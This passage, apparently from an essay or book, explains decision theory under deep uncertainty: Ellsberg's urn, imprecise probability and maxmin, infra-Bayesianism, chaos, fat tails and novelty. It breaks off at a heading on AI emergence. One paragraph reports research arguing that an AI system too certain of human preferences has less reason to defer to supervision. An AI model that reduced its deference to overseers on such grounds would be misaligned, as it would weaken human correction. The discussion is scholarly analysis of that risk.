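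Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2018), in *Ambiguity aversion is not universal*, reproduced ambiguity aversion for moderately likely gains, but found that it was no longer the usual pattern for losses or less likely events. A planner worried about catastrophe deals mostly with unlikely losses, so Ellsberg's urn is weak evidence of how people would judge such cases. Evidence of how people choose also doesn't settle how they ought to choose, which was the question that interested Ellsberg.

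### Sets of probabilities and the maxmin rule

We can represent what people know about the urn with the set of all probability distributions that fit the facts. In each one, red has a probability of 1/3, black has anything from 0 to 2/3, and yellow has the rest. Philosophers call this a credal set, and they call the theories that use such sets imprecise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each member holds one exact opinion. The set contains more information than a separate range for each colour, because it also shows that the probabilities of black and yellow always add up to 2/3, so the chance of drawing one or the other is exactly 2/3.

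Sets of probabilities can also arise from exact figures. Suppose each of two backup pumps fails in 10 per cent of emergencies, and nobody knows whether the failures are connected. The chance that both fail could be anything from 0 to 10 per cent. An engineer who puts it at 1 per cent has assumed that the failures are independent.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, two Israeli economists, proposed the best-known rule for choosing with such a set in *Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior* (1989). The decision-maker works out the expected utility of each act under every distribution in the set and keeps the lowest figure, then chooses the act whose lowest figure is highest. If *C* is the set of distributions, the score of an act *f* is

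V(*f*) = the minimum, over all *p* in *C*, of Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*)),

where the sum runs over the states *s* and *u* is the utility of what the act yields in each. If utility is simply money, the four bets on the urn come out as follows.

| Bet | Lowest expected value (€) | Highest expected value (€) | Expected value if 30 balls are black (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Black | 0 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
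| Red or yellow | 33.3 | 100 | 66.7 |
| Black or yellow | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

The lowest expected payoff is 33.3 for red and 0 for black, and it is 66.7 for black or yellow and 33.3 for red or yellow, so the rule gives the usual pair of choices. It avoids the contradiction because it can use different distributions for different bets. The worst case for a bet on black is an urn with no black balls, while the worst case for red or yellow is an urn with 60 black balls. Comparing only the worst outcomes would not separate the bets, since any of them can pay nothing.

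The scores depend heavily on which distributions are in the set. If a reliable person had established that there were between 20 and 40 black balls, black would score 22.2 and red or yellow 55.6. If the set for some event contains every probability from 0 to 1, the score depends only on the worst outcome, however far-fetched. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone who obeys their axioms chooses as if using some set of probabilities, but the axioms do not ensure that the set is sensible.

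Ellsberg's own rule was less pessimistic. It used a weighted average of the worst expected value and the expected value under the person's best estimate. If the best estimate is an equal split of black and yellow, and it gets a weight of one quarter, black scores 8.3 and red or yellow scores 41.7, which still produces the usual choices.

### Walley's buying and selling prices

Anna, who would buy a €1 rain ticket for up to €0.40 and sell one for €0.60 or more, was safe from any sure loss. In 1991 the statistician Peter Walley built a general theory on such pairs of prices, developing an idea that Cedric Smith had published thirty years earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* explains that Walley dropped de Finetti's single price for buying and selling but kept more modest assumptions. People should accept bets that always win, reject bets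 that always lose, and accept two bets together if they would accept each one separately.

Under these conditions, the most a person will pay for two tickets together must be at least the sum of the most they will pay for each. Anna will pay up to €0.40 for a ticket on rain and up to €0.40 for one on no rain, but she should pay up to €1 for the pair, because it is certain to return €1. The lowest price at which she will sell a rain ticket is €1 minus the most she will pay for a no-rain ticket, or €0.60.

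Walley's conditions hold exactly when some set of probabilities gives every buying price as the ticket's lowest expected value. On Ellsberg's urn, someone who sets prices this way would pay up to €33.30 for the bet on red and nothing for the bet on black, which are the maxmin scores. They would sell the bet on black for no less than €66.70. The sure-loss argument therefore supports sets of probabilities at least as well as single ones, and from weaker assumptions. The result is also weaker, because different sets can lead to the same prices.

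Sets of probabilities are harder to check against results than single probabilities. Under the squared-error score, forecasters expect to score best by reporting the exact probability they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proof by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2012) that no single-number score can reward honest ranges in the same way. Someone who puts a danger at 3 to 30 per cent may be describing their evidence faithfully, but their forecast is difficult to grade.

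### When new information arrives

The maxmin rule can make people abandon their own plans. Suppose that after the draw from Ellsberg's urn, somebody announces whether the ball is yellow. If it is yellow, the bet on red or yellow and the bet on black or yellow both win, so the choice between them matters only if the ball is not yellow. In that case, a maxmin chooser who planned to bet on black or yellow updates every distribution in the set. The probability of red then ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the probability of black from 0 to 2/3. The bet on red or yellow is now worth at least €33.30, while the bet on black or yellow may be worth nothing, so the chooser wants to switch.

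This can cost money. Suppose the chooser starts with a free ticket on red or yellow and pays €10 to exchange it for one on black or yellow, whose worst expected value is twice as high. If the chooser then learns that the ball is not yellow, they pay another €10 to change back. Whatever the colour, they end up at least €10 worse off than if they had kept the first ticket.

They can avoid the loss by carrying out the plan they made before the announcement, or by foreseeing the second exchange and refusing the first. Both remedies have a drawback. According to *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism* (2020), models of ambiguity aversion over time have to give up one of two principles that most theorists consider rational. The first is dynamic consistency, which means following through on one's plans. The second is consequentialism, which means ignoring, after news arrives, what would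 have happened had the news been different. Someone who keeps the bet on black because it was once part of a good bet on black or yellow has given up consequentialism.

Learning can also widen the set of probabilities, an effect statisticians call dilation. In an example from the philosopher Roger White, Ben knows nothing about the answer to a yes-or-no question. A friend paints the right answer on the heads side of a fair coin and the wrong one on the tails side, then tosses it out of Ben's sight. Ben gives heads a probability of exactly one half. Then he sees the coin lying with "yes" on top. It has landed heads only if the right answer is yes, and his probability for that is anything from 0 to 1, so his probability for heads now has the same range. Seeing "no" would have had the same effect.

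Defenders of imprecise probability reply that what Ben saw was relevant. Seeing "yes" would have been strong evidence for heads if he had been nearly sure that the answer was yes, and strong evidence for tails if he had been nearly sure that it was no. His committee contains both opinions, and each member has updated correctly. This explains why the range widens, but the widening can still harm his decisions. Before looking, Ben would accept a bet that wins €60 on heads and loses €40 on tails, worth €10 on average. After looking, his worst case is losing €40, so he refuses the bet under the maxmin rule. He might pay not to look, although for someone with exact probabilities free information never makes a decision worse on average.

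The opposite problem is a set of probabilities that never narrows. Suppose someone allows every probability from 0 to 1 for a theory, then finds evidence nine times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. The range is still 0 to 1, because no evidence can change a probability of exactly 0 or 1, and the updated probabilities still include every value between them. Walley answered that total ignorance is a poor starting point for practical work, and that evidence can narrow a range that starts slightly smaller. With a starting range of 0.1 to 0.9, the same evidence gives 0.5 to about 0.99, and a second, equally strong piece gives 0.9 to about 0.999. But the person must then justify starting at 0.1 rather than 0.01, which is much like having to justify an exact probability, as they were trying to avoid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends sets on practical grounds, as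 a model detailed enough for many problems, and accepts that their boundaries are idealized.

### Options without a ranking

Many theorists who use sets of probabilities reject the maxmin rule as too pessimistic. They would call one act better than another only if it has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. Under this rule, a bet on heads and a bet on tails with a coin of unknown bias are incomparable. They remain incomparable if the prize for heads rises by €1, just as €10 did not settle the choice for the person torn between two careers.

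The philosopher Adam Elga objected in 2010 that such a person could turn down a guaranteed gain. Bet A loses €10 if a coin lands heads and wins €15 if it lands tails. Bet B wins €15 on heads and loses €10 on tails. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain €5. But if the bets are offered one after the other, each is incomparable with doing nothing, so the person may refuse both. Elga concluded that rational people need exact probabilities.

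Chandler replied that at least one rule for imprecise probabilities satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle, and that Elga had given no good reason for the stronger one. Elga later acknowledged that some rules do forbid refusing both bets. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele found that these rules give odd results in other problems, and they argue that a rule may permit both refusals as long as it does not require them. Elga's example also assumes that the person knows both bets are coming, and so can treat them as a single bet that is worth taking under every distribution. Without that knowledge, refusing a bet that might lose €10 is not obviously a mistake.

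Incomparable options also matter for AI systems that learn what people want from their choices between pairs of answers. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that developers usually make people pick one answer. Someone who cannot compare the two may choose one today and the other tomorrow, and so appear irrational. A system that is too certain of what she wants then has less reason to defer to her. Benavoli and his colleagues prove that when people are not perfectly rational, a system will remain under their supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about their preferences. They also want developers to let people answer that they can't choose. Their argument is a good reason to record missing preferences, but a system that has to act still needs a way to choose.

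### Outcomes nobody has listed

A credal set can contain many probability distributions, but they all cover the same list of outcomes. Every distribution for Ellsberg's urn divides a total probability of 1 among red, black and yellow. If the urn also contains a green ball, no distribution in the set assigns a probability to drawing it, not even zero. Adding more distributions over the three colours does not fix this, and the maxmin rule cannot guard against a worst case that is missing from the list.

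Unawareness is hard to model, even for a theorist who knows what a person has missed. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) showed that, under a few plausible conditions, the usual model, which has one fixed list of states, cannot describe someone who knows some things and is unaware of others. One condition is that a person who is unaware of something is also unaware of being unaware of it. Later theorists therefore used several lists, some more detailed than others, and let a person reason with a less detailed list than the theorist's.

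Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø studied how people should revise their beliefs after discovering a new outcome, in *"Reverse Bayesianism": A Choice-Based Theory of Growing Awareness* (2013). They defined a state by what each available act would lead to, so two acts and two possible outcomes give four states, and discovering a third outcome makes nine. Their axioms about choices before and after the discovery imply that the old states keep their relative probabilities.

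Suppose Clara hears noises in her loft and gives mice a probability of 70 per cent and pipes 30 per cent. Then she thinks of squirrels for the first time and gives them 20 per cent. Under the rule, the probability of mice falls to 56 per cent and that of pipes to 24, which keeps the ratio of seven to three. The name comes from running ordinary updating backwards. If Clara later learns that squirrels aren't the cause, Bayes' rule takes her back to 70 and 30.

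The rule does not determine how much probability squirrels should get, and keeping the old ratio is not always right. Clara may have been 70 per cent sure that the noise came from an animal, with mice the only animal she had thought of. The 20 per cent for squirrels should then come from the 70 per cent for mice, leaving mice at 50 per cent and pipes at 30. The philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson have argued against the rule as a general requirement because becoming aware of something can change how people see the possibilities they had already considered. Their criticism fits Binmore's view that no formula connects beliefs from before and after such a surprise.

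### The "something else" category

Clara could have followed Soares's advice and put "something else" on her list from the start, with a probability of, say, 10 per cent. Mice would then have 63 per cent and pipes 27. This catch-all would stop her from being certain that one of her named explanations is true. When she thought of squirrels, she could take some of their probability from the catch-all.

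Planners can sometimes use records to estimate how much probability to give the catch-all. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, which he credited to Alan Turing. If a company has logged 400 accidents, and 20 of them are the only one of their kind, the chance that the next accident will be of a kind not in the log is about 20 in 400, or 5 per cent. The method assumes that future accidents come from the same source as past ones, so it is little help with a new technology.

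It is hard to update the probability of the catch-all, "something else", on new evidence. Suppose Clara hears scratching, which she would expect half the time if the cause were mice and a tenth of the time if it were pipes. Mice become about twelve times as likely as pipes, whatever else might be in the loft. But she can't say how often "something else" would make that sound. If it never would, the probability of the catch-all falls to zero, and if it always would, the probability rises from 10 per cent to about 23 per cent.

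Choosing is even harder when nobody knows how bad the surprise would be. If Clara imagines that it could be any disaster, every act may have the same worst case, and then the maxmin rule cannot rank them. She can still make some comparisons. If two acts are equally exposed to whatever is missing from the list, she can ignore it when comparing them. And if an investor can lose at most €1,000 on a project, that limit also covers surprises, provided that none of them can break it.

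### Infra-Bayesianism

AI researchers face a version of the incomplete-list problem when they try to prove how a learning system will behave. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each a full description of its environment. The standard proofs that its predictions will become accurate require the true description to be on the list. *Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory by the AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, addresses cases where the true description is missing.

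*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses coin tosses to illustrate the problem. A learner assumes that the tosses are independent and that all biases are equally likely, the same assumptions that gave a probability of 11/12 for another head after ten in a row. The coin actually gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. At the end of every run, the learner gives a probability of about 60 to 67 per cent that the same side will come up again, but the coin always switches. More data never corrects the error, because the learner's hypotheses do not include the true pattern.

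An AI system in the real world is likely to face this difficulty, because an exact model of a world that includes the system itself would need more computing power than the system has. In an interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy said that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". A reader of the coin-toss essay objected that learners do not always need to simulate what they are learning about, since testing two very hard-to-compute functions on one easy input can be enough to tell them apart. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that any hypothesis list that people could write down and a machine could learn from is unlikely to include an exact description of the universe.

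*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents the theory as an extension of imprecise probability. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions or a more general object. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* notes that such sets are a special case of these objects. A set can describe one part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, "every second toss is heads" is the set of all distributions in which that is true, whatever happens on the other tosses. The agent judges each policy by its worst expected result over the set, as Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed.

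The essay's main example is a bet against Omega, an opponent who knows the answers to two yes-or-no questions and can predict how people will reply. Omega chooses which question to ask. A right answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian, thinks each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, so he values the bet at 5 cents and accepts. But he has only a one in four chance of being right on both questions, and if he isn't, Omega can pick one he will get wrong. His true expected result is 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1, a loss of 47.5 cents. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a set that includes every way Omega might choose the question. In the worst case, she expects to lose by betting, so she refuses. Bob could also avoid this loss, but according to the essay he would have to give up the assumption that his reply has no effect on the right answer. A real gambler might refuse out of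 suspicion, as some people may have done with Ellsberg's urn, and Ingrid can be equally cautious without an exact model of Omega.

The theory guarantees a minimum level of performance. If the true environment belongs to one of the agent's sets, and the agent can learn which one from experience, then in the long run it will do nearly as well as if it had known the right set from the start and faced the worst environment in it. An agent betting at even odds on the tosses would learn to win every second bet and could safely decline the others.

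The guarantee fails if none of the sets contains the truth, for instance if every second toss stops being heads. A very broad set is more likely to contain the truth, but the minimum it guarantees may be too low to be useful. The agent also needs a definite list of possible observations and a score for each sequence of them, so people must still decide how good or bad unforeseen events would be. The agent can learn from experience only if early mistakes do not ruin its later prospects. Researchers call such an irreversible mistake a trap, and an agent that does not already know which actions are traps cannot safely find out by trying them.

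## Why complex systems can defeat probability estimates

Road traffic is a complex system, but insurers predict its accidents well. Whether the odds can be known depends on what makes a system hard to predict, which may be chaos, a lack of computational shortcuts, fat tails, feedback or novelty. People often reason more broadly that if a system is complex, nobody can know the odds. The development researcher Ian Scoones argues along these lines in *It is time for the world to embrace uncertainty*. He thinks that policies based on calculating and controlling risk fail in a complex, turbulent world, and that uncertainty and ignorance are much more common than calculable risk.

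### Chaos

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state quickly grow into large ones. The standard example is the logistic map, a toy model of an animal population. It uses a rule with no randomness, which replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4*x*(1 − *x*) and then does the same to each result. Starting from 0.3, the sequence runs 0.84, 0.538, 0.994, 0.022 and so on.

Suppose someone measures the starting value with an error of one part in ten billion. The error roughly doubles at each step, so after about 33 steps it is as large as the whole range and the forecast is worthless. A measurement a thousand times as accurate would extend the forecast by only about ten steps.

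The long-run frequencies are still known. From almost any starting value, about 20 per cent of the values in the sequence fall below 0.1, while only about 6 per cent fall in the equally wide interval between 0.45 and 0.55. The exact share below any value *x* is (2/π) × arcsin(√*x*). Werndl (2009), in *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?*, notes that such long-run shares can serve as probabilities, and argues that chaos is special because the distant past becomes almost irrelevant to them. Even if someone measured the value to ten decimal places 100 steps ago, the chance that it is now below 0.1 is still about 20 per cent.

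Someone with the right equation can treat chaos as calculable risk. Chaos is also distinct from complexity. The logistic map can be chaotic with only one variable, and *The Implications of Interactions for Science and Philosophy* (2011) gives examples of complex systems that are not chaotic.

A nearly correct equation may not be enough to give reliable probabilities. In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) imagined a pond whose fish population follows a law slightly different from the logistic map. The two laws differ by at most 0.005 in any one week. Frigg and colleagues ran 1,024 closely spaced starting populations forward under both laws. The two sets of forecasts matched well after two and four weeks but hardly overlapped after eight. When they repeated this from 2,048 different starting points, the two laws gave similar probabilities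 at eight weeks in only about a quarter of cases.

They then imagined that a forecaster with the slightly wrong law opened a casino and took bets on the fish population four weeks ahead, when the forecasts still looked good. The casino started with £1 million, and its customers knew no more than it did. In most of the 2,048 versions, they still bankrupted it within a few rounds, and no version lasted beyond 40. The two laws' forecasts became similar again after 16 to 32 weeks, as both approached the long-run shares, but Frigg and colleagues warn that this will not happen in every system.

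They conclude that anyone who uses such a model for prediction should first have to show that small errors in it do not matter. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, object that no mathematical result shows that models are normally so sensitive to small errors. Climate modellers usually find that changing details of their models changes the results little. Hurricane Sandy was an exception. A week or more before it reached New York in 2012, a European weather model forecast its landfall accurately, while an American model with a slightly different structure predicted that the storm would head out to sea. Nabergall and colleagues want each model judged on the evidence about it. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, maintain that these criticisms fail. Judging case by case works for weather because forecasters can check their probabilities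 every day. Planners without such a record cannot tell a good model from a misleading one, so it seems right to require them to show first that small errors do not matter.

### Systems without a shortcut

The fastest way to find out what some systems will do is to run them. Stephen Wolfram, a scientist and software developer, calls this computational irreducibility in *Computation All the Way Down*. He argues that it can prevent people from predicting a system's behavior even when they know all its rules.

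Stephen Wolfram's best-known examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule gives the next colour for each, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. One of them, rule 110, can carry out any computation a computer can, so there is no general shortcut for predicting its behaviour.

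Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested whether people can predict such systems when they do not need every detail. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and looked for a rule that would predict the blocks without tracking the cells. They found one for 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automata. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random, but if a block of three cells counts as black only when all three are black, a very simple rule predicts the blocks exactly. For rule 110, they found only a trivial prediction, that one five-cell pattern never appears after the start. A coarse forecast may therefore exist but be useless. Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, agrees that irreducible systems always have some features that people can predict with limited effort.

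People can also simulate a system many times and count the results. If a model of a power grid collapses in 30 of 1,000 runs from random starting conditions, the estimated chance of collapse is 3 per cent, with a standard error of about half a percentage point. This method requires an accurate model that runs quickly. Estimating the chance of a rare event takes very many runs. An accident with a one in a million chance per run would probably not occur at all in 100,000 runs.

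In a few cases, simulation fails in principle. In *How to lose at Monte Carlo*, Rojas and Yampolsky (2019) replaced the 4 in the logistic map with other numbers. They proved that for some of them, almost every starting value leads to the same long-run shares, but no computer program can calculate those shares. Such numbers are rare, but Rojas and Yampolsky suspect similar cases could be common in systems with more variables.

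Random noise can remove this obstacle. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012), in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, proved that in a broad class of systems, a small random disturbance at each step makes the long-run frequencies computable. Natural systems are noisy, so the amount of computation a simulation needs is usually a more serious problem than computability. Computers, however, are designed to resist noise, and Braverman and colleagues acknowledge that a computer with unlimited memory would keep its full computational power despite noise.

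### Fat tails

A distribution has a fat tail if rare, extreme events account for much of the expected loss. A common example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds *x* times the minimum loss is 1/*x*^α. The lower α is, the fatter the tail. The table shows the effect of α when the minimum loss is €1 million.

| Exponent α | Expected loss (€ million) | Share of expected loss from the worst 1% of events | Expected loss if each loss is capped at €100 million (€ million) |
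|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 5% | 1.5 |
| 1.2 | 6 | 46% | 4.0 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 66% | 4.7 |
| 1.05 | 21 | 80% | 5.1 |

Records can be badly misleading when the exponent is close to 1. A company with records of 50 events has about a 60 per cent chance of having seen none of the worst 1 per cent of events. With an exponent of 1.1, the other 99 per cent have an average loss of €3.8 million, about a third of the true average. Even with 100 events, the company's estimate of the exponent would have a standard error of about 0.11, which is too large to tell 1.05 from 1.2, although the expected loss is more than three times as high at 1.05. At an exponent of 1 or below, the expected loss is infinite.

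Someone who knows the exponent of a fat tail can thus calculate the risk, but someone who has to estimate it often faces ambiguity. A cap on an insurer's losses makes its expected loss much less sensitive to the exponent. An insurer that pays at most €100 million per event can expect to pay between €4.0 million and €5.1 million for any exponent from 1.05 to 1.2. Someone else bears any losses above the cap.

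The writer and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb drew wide attention to the danger of relying on past records in *The Black Swan* (2007). He defined a black swan as an event that lies outside normal expectations, has an extreme impact, and seems explicable afterwards. Kay distinguishes unlikely events in the tail of a known distribution from extreme events that nobody had imagined, and thinks the unimagined ones usually cause crises. Better estimates of the exponent help only with events in a known tail.

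Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) argued that fat tails could overwhelm cost-benefit analysis of climate policy. Limited data about how the climate responds to greenhouse gases leave a fat tail of terrible outcomes, and an extra euro is worth more to people the poorer they are. Suppose each further tenfold fall in consumption is ten times less likely than the last but makes an extra euro a hundred times as valuable. Each fall then adds ten times more than the last to the expected value of a euro saved for the future, so the total is infinite. Weitzman called his general result the dismal theorem.

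William Nordhaus, another economist, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. One is that the value of an extra euro rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If that value has an upper limit, or if consumption cannot fall below some minimum above zero, the total is finite. Weitzman accepted that some limit must exist in practice, but thought the answer would depend heavily on where it lay. The theorem shows that an assumption about the most extreme cases can decide the result, but not that climate policy is worth an infinite amount.

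### Feedback and linked failures

Forecasts can change what they forecast, an effect researchers call performative prediction. Kolt and colleagues give the example of algorithms that predict house prices. The predictions influence what people pay, and those prices then influence the next predictions.

Suppose a bank has a 2 per cent chance of failing this year if nobody publishes a forecast. Each percentage point in a published forecast adds half a point to that chance, because some depositors withdraw their money. A forecast of 2 per cent therefore raises the true chance to 3 per cent, but a forecast of 4 per cent is correct, because 2 + 4/2 = 4. Forecasters can allow for the effect of their forecasts if they know how people will react.

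If depositors react more sharply, there may be more than one correct forecast. If the forecast chance of failure is close to zero, depositors stay and the bank almost certainly survives, but if it is close to 100 per cent, they all leave and the bank almost certainly fails. The probability of failure then depends partly on what people expect, and the bank's accounts alone do not determine it.

Parts of a machine can also affect one another in ways that people fail to foresee. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in technologies that combine complex interactions with tight coupling. In a tightly coupled system, a failure in one part affects others before anyone can step in. One of his main examples was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where several small faults combined and the operators misunderstood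 what was happening. He called such accidents normal, even if they are rare, because they come from the way the system is built. He thought extra safety devices may not help because they add more interactions.

Engineers who multiply the failure rates of separate parts will underestimate the chance of linked failures, such as two backup pumps failing together. Kolt and colleagues describe how power cuts can cause internet failures that lead to more power cuts. They also point out that many AI products are built on the same few general-purpose models, so a flaw in one model can appear in all the products built on it at once. If linked failures have happened often enough, engineers can learn from records how strongly they are linked. Otherwise, they have to trace the connections themselves and may miss some.

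### Possibilities nobody can list

We know the possible outcomes for the logistic map, whose values stay between 0 and 1, and for a bank, which either fails or survives. With novelty, the list of possible outcomes is incomplete, and this can happen in two ways.

One reason is that any description of a system leaves something out, and nobody can be sure in advance which omissions are harmless. Nabergall and colleagues mention the ozone hole over Antarctica, which depends on chemical reactions on the surface of polar clouds in the presence of industrial gases called CFCs. Scientists could not have predicted the hole from a model without those reactions, whatever starting conditions they tried. The reactions were possible all along, but someone had to realise that they mattered. Research can reduce this kind of ignorance, because it concerns things that already exist, but can never eliminate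 it.

The other reason is that people create new possibilities. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on the growth of knowledge, which nobody can predict either. Kay's example of the wheel is the same argument applied to a single invention. Popper did not think this ruled out every social prediction.

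New possibilities also make others possible. The biologist Stuart Kauffman calls the states that a system can reach in one step the "adjacent possible". *Beyond networks, towards adaptive systems* (2024) explains that each step changes which steps can come next, so nobody can list in advance all the conditions that will shape the system's future. Ride-hailing apps, for instance, became practical only after many people had smartphones, which needed small screens, good batteries and mobile data networks.

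*The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (2024) defines open-endedness formally. If *P*ₜ is the set of possibilities for an observer at time *t*, the sequence of these sets is open-ended if *P*ₜ₊₁ contains something that *P*ₜ does not. Because the definition refers to an observer, it does not distinguish between the world gaining a new possibility and a person noticing an existing one. For example, Clara's loft would count as open-ended when she first thought of squirrels, even if that possibility already existed.

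### The uses of an engine block

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) apply the adjacent possible to the uses of objects and infer a limit on AI. An engine block powers a car, but people can also use one as a tractor chassis, a paperweight or a tool for cracking coconuts. Its possible uses depend on people's goals, their abilities and what else is available, all of which change. Nobody can deduce one use from another, because a paperweight has to be heavy while a coconut cracker also needs hard corners. Roli and colleagues conclude that a complete list of uses is impossible.

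Roli and colleagues then argue that algorithms can only recombine the categories they start with. Given the facts that an engine block has hard corners, hard corners break brittle things, and coconuts are brittle, a program could work out that the block cracks coconuts. But they would not count that as discovering a new use. A robot might knock into the block by chance and detect that it is hard and sharp, but in their view it would not recognize that this mattered. People, crows and even bacteria can find new uses because they have needs and goals of their own. Roli and colleagues therefore hold that algorithms can never achieve artificial general intelligence, meaning the full range of abilities found in natural intelligence. They also argue that mathematical discovery requires insight that no algorithm has. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, bases a similar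 conclusion on the fact that living things build and maintain themselves.

The step from lists to algorithms is weak, because a few rules can generate more items than anyone could list, as the rules of grammar do with sentences. A program that knows enough about weight, hardness and shape could find uses that no programmer had thought of, even though no use follows from another. Roli and colleagues would reply that those uses were implicit in what the program started with, but a critic could say that about anything a machine did, which makes their claim hard to test. A commenter in the online discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* disputes another premise, that the behaviour of AI systems does not arise from the history of their internal organisation, by arguing that a language model's trained weights are exactly such a history.

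The experimental evidence is mixed. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) gave ten AI models 14,000 household problems that called for a suitable, often unusual, use of an object. On average, the models chose the right object in 51 per cent of tasks, and both the right object and the right part of it in only 19 per cent. GPT-5.2, the newest OpenAI model tested, chose the intended object and part in just 18 per cent, even though it had written the list of 157,000 uses on which the tasks were based. Some of the answers marked wrong may therefore have been reasonable alternatives, which would weaken the low scores as evidence for the limit.

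Other AI systems have done things that the limit seems to exclude. In 2025, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write programs and automatic tests to select the best ones for further improvement. It found an algorithm that multiplies two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, needs 49. In 2024, Google researchers reported in *From Naptime to Big Sleep* that their AI agent had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. The flaw allowed behavior that the program's developers had neither intended nor known about.

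The claim that algorithms cannot find new uses or have mathematical insights now looks wrong. Roli and colleagues could object that the algorithm was already implicit in the rules of mathematics, but so is every proof by a human mathematician, and they count those discoveries as insight. The results do not test the claim that algorithms cannot choose their own goals, because people set both tasks.

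The premise about lists is still plausible, and it matters more if AI systems can find uses that their developers have missed. In that case, a developer's list of what a general-purpose system might do will have gaps, just as a list of what people might do with an engine block would.

Planners can sometimes avoid this problem by describing outcomes more broadly. A 150-kilogram engine block that falls ten metres releases about 15 kilojoules of energy, whatever anyone was using it for, and hospitals can count injuries from engine blocks without knowing all their uses. Roli and colleagues accept that formal models are adequate for many purposes and that people can extend them when something new turns up. But a broad category supports a useful estimate only if there is a record of similar harm or a known limit on how bad it could be, and a new technology may have neither.

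### Predictable totals

Many complex systems are much easier to predict as a whole than part by part. A litre of air contains about 25 thousand billion billion molecules, and nobody can follow them all. Yet the share of them in the left half of the container typically differs from one half by only a few parts in a trillion, which is why the pressure is so steady. According to *Complex Systems*, scientists originally used probability in such problems because there were so many particles, and recognised only in the second half of the twentieth century that chaotic systems with few parts need it too.

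Insurance pools work in a similar way, as long as the losses are fairly independent, no single loss dominates the total, and the process producing them stays much the same. For the car insurer with a million independent drivers, the standard deviation was 218 accidents. If a common cause such as icy roads creates a correlation of 0.001 between any two drivers' accidents, the standard deviation rises to about 6,900, or nearly 14 per cent of the expected total.

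Fat tails can make pooling risks almost useless. With ordinary losses, an insurer can halve the typical error in its average loss per policy by selling four times as many policies. It would need about 2,000 times as many if the losses were independent and followed a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.1.

### Sorting a case by its source of uncertainty

Someone who hears that a system is too complex for probabilities can ask five questions about it.

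| Question | Source of uncertainty if the answer is yes | What people may still be able to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Do small errors in measurement grow quickly? | Chaos | Long-run frequencies, if the model is good enough |
| Is running the system the only way to see what it will do? | Irreducibility | Frequencies from many simulations, and some coarse features |
| Could a few events cause most of the total loss? | Fat tails | Losses up to a cap, and a range for the rest |
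| Do forecasts change behaviour, or can parts fail together? | Feedback | Forecasts that allow for reactions, and correlations seen in past data |
| Could outcomes arise that nobody has listed? | Novelty | Broad kinds of harm, if they have a record or a known limit |

Several of these problems can occur together, as in Kolt and colleagues' example of an automated share-trading tool that many firms rely on. Past prices may give good estimates of ordinary daily losses, but not of the rare crashes that cost the most. If the firms' tools all sell at once, each firm's own trading record will understate the danger. And if the tool can devise new strategies, its owners cannot learn everything it might do from more price data.

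## What "emergence" means, and how the word is used about AI

People who doubt that anyone can assign probabilities to what AI will do often call its abilities emergent. The word has at least four technical meanings, and only some of them imply that emergent behaviour is hard to predict. The Game of Life, a computer simulation, is simple enough to test all four.

The mathematician John Conway devised the game, which runs on a grid of cells, each either live or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its neighbours are live. One pattern of five live cells, the glider, returns to its original shape every four steps, having moved one cell diagonally.

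### Four senses of the word

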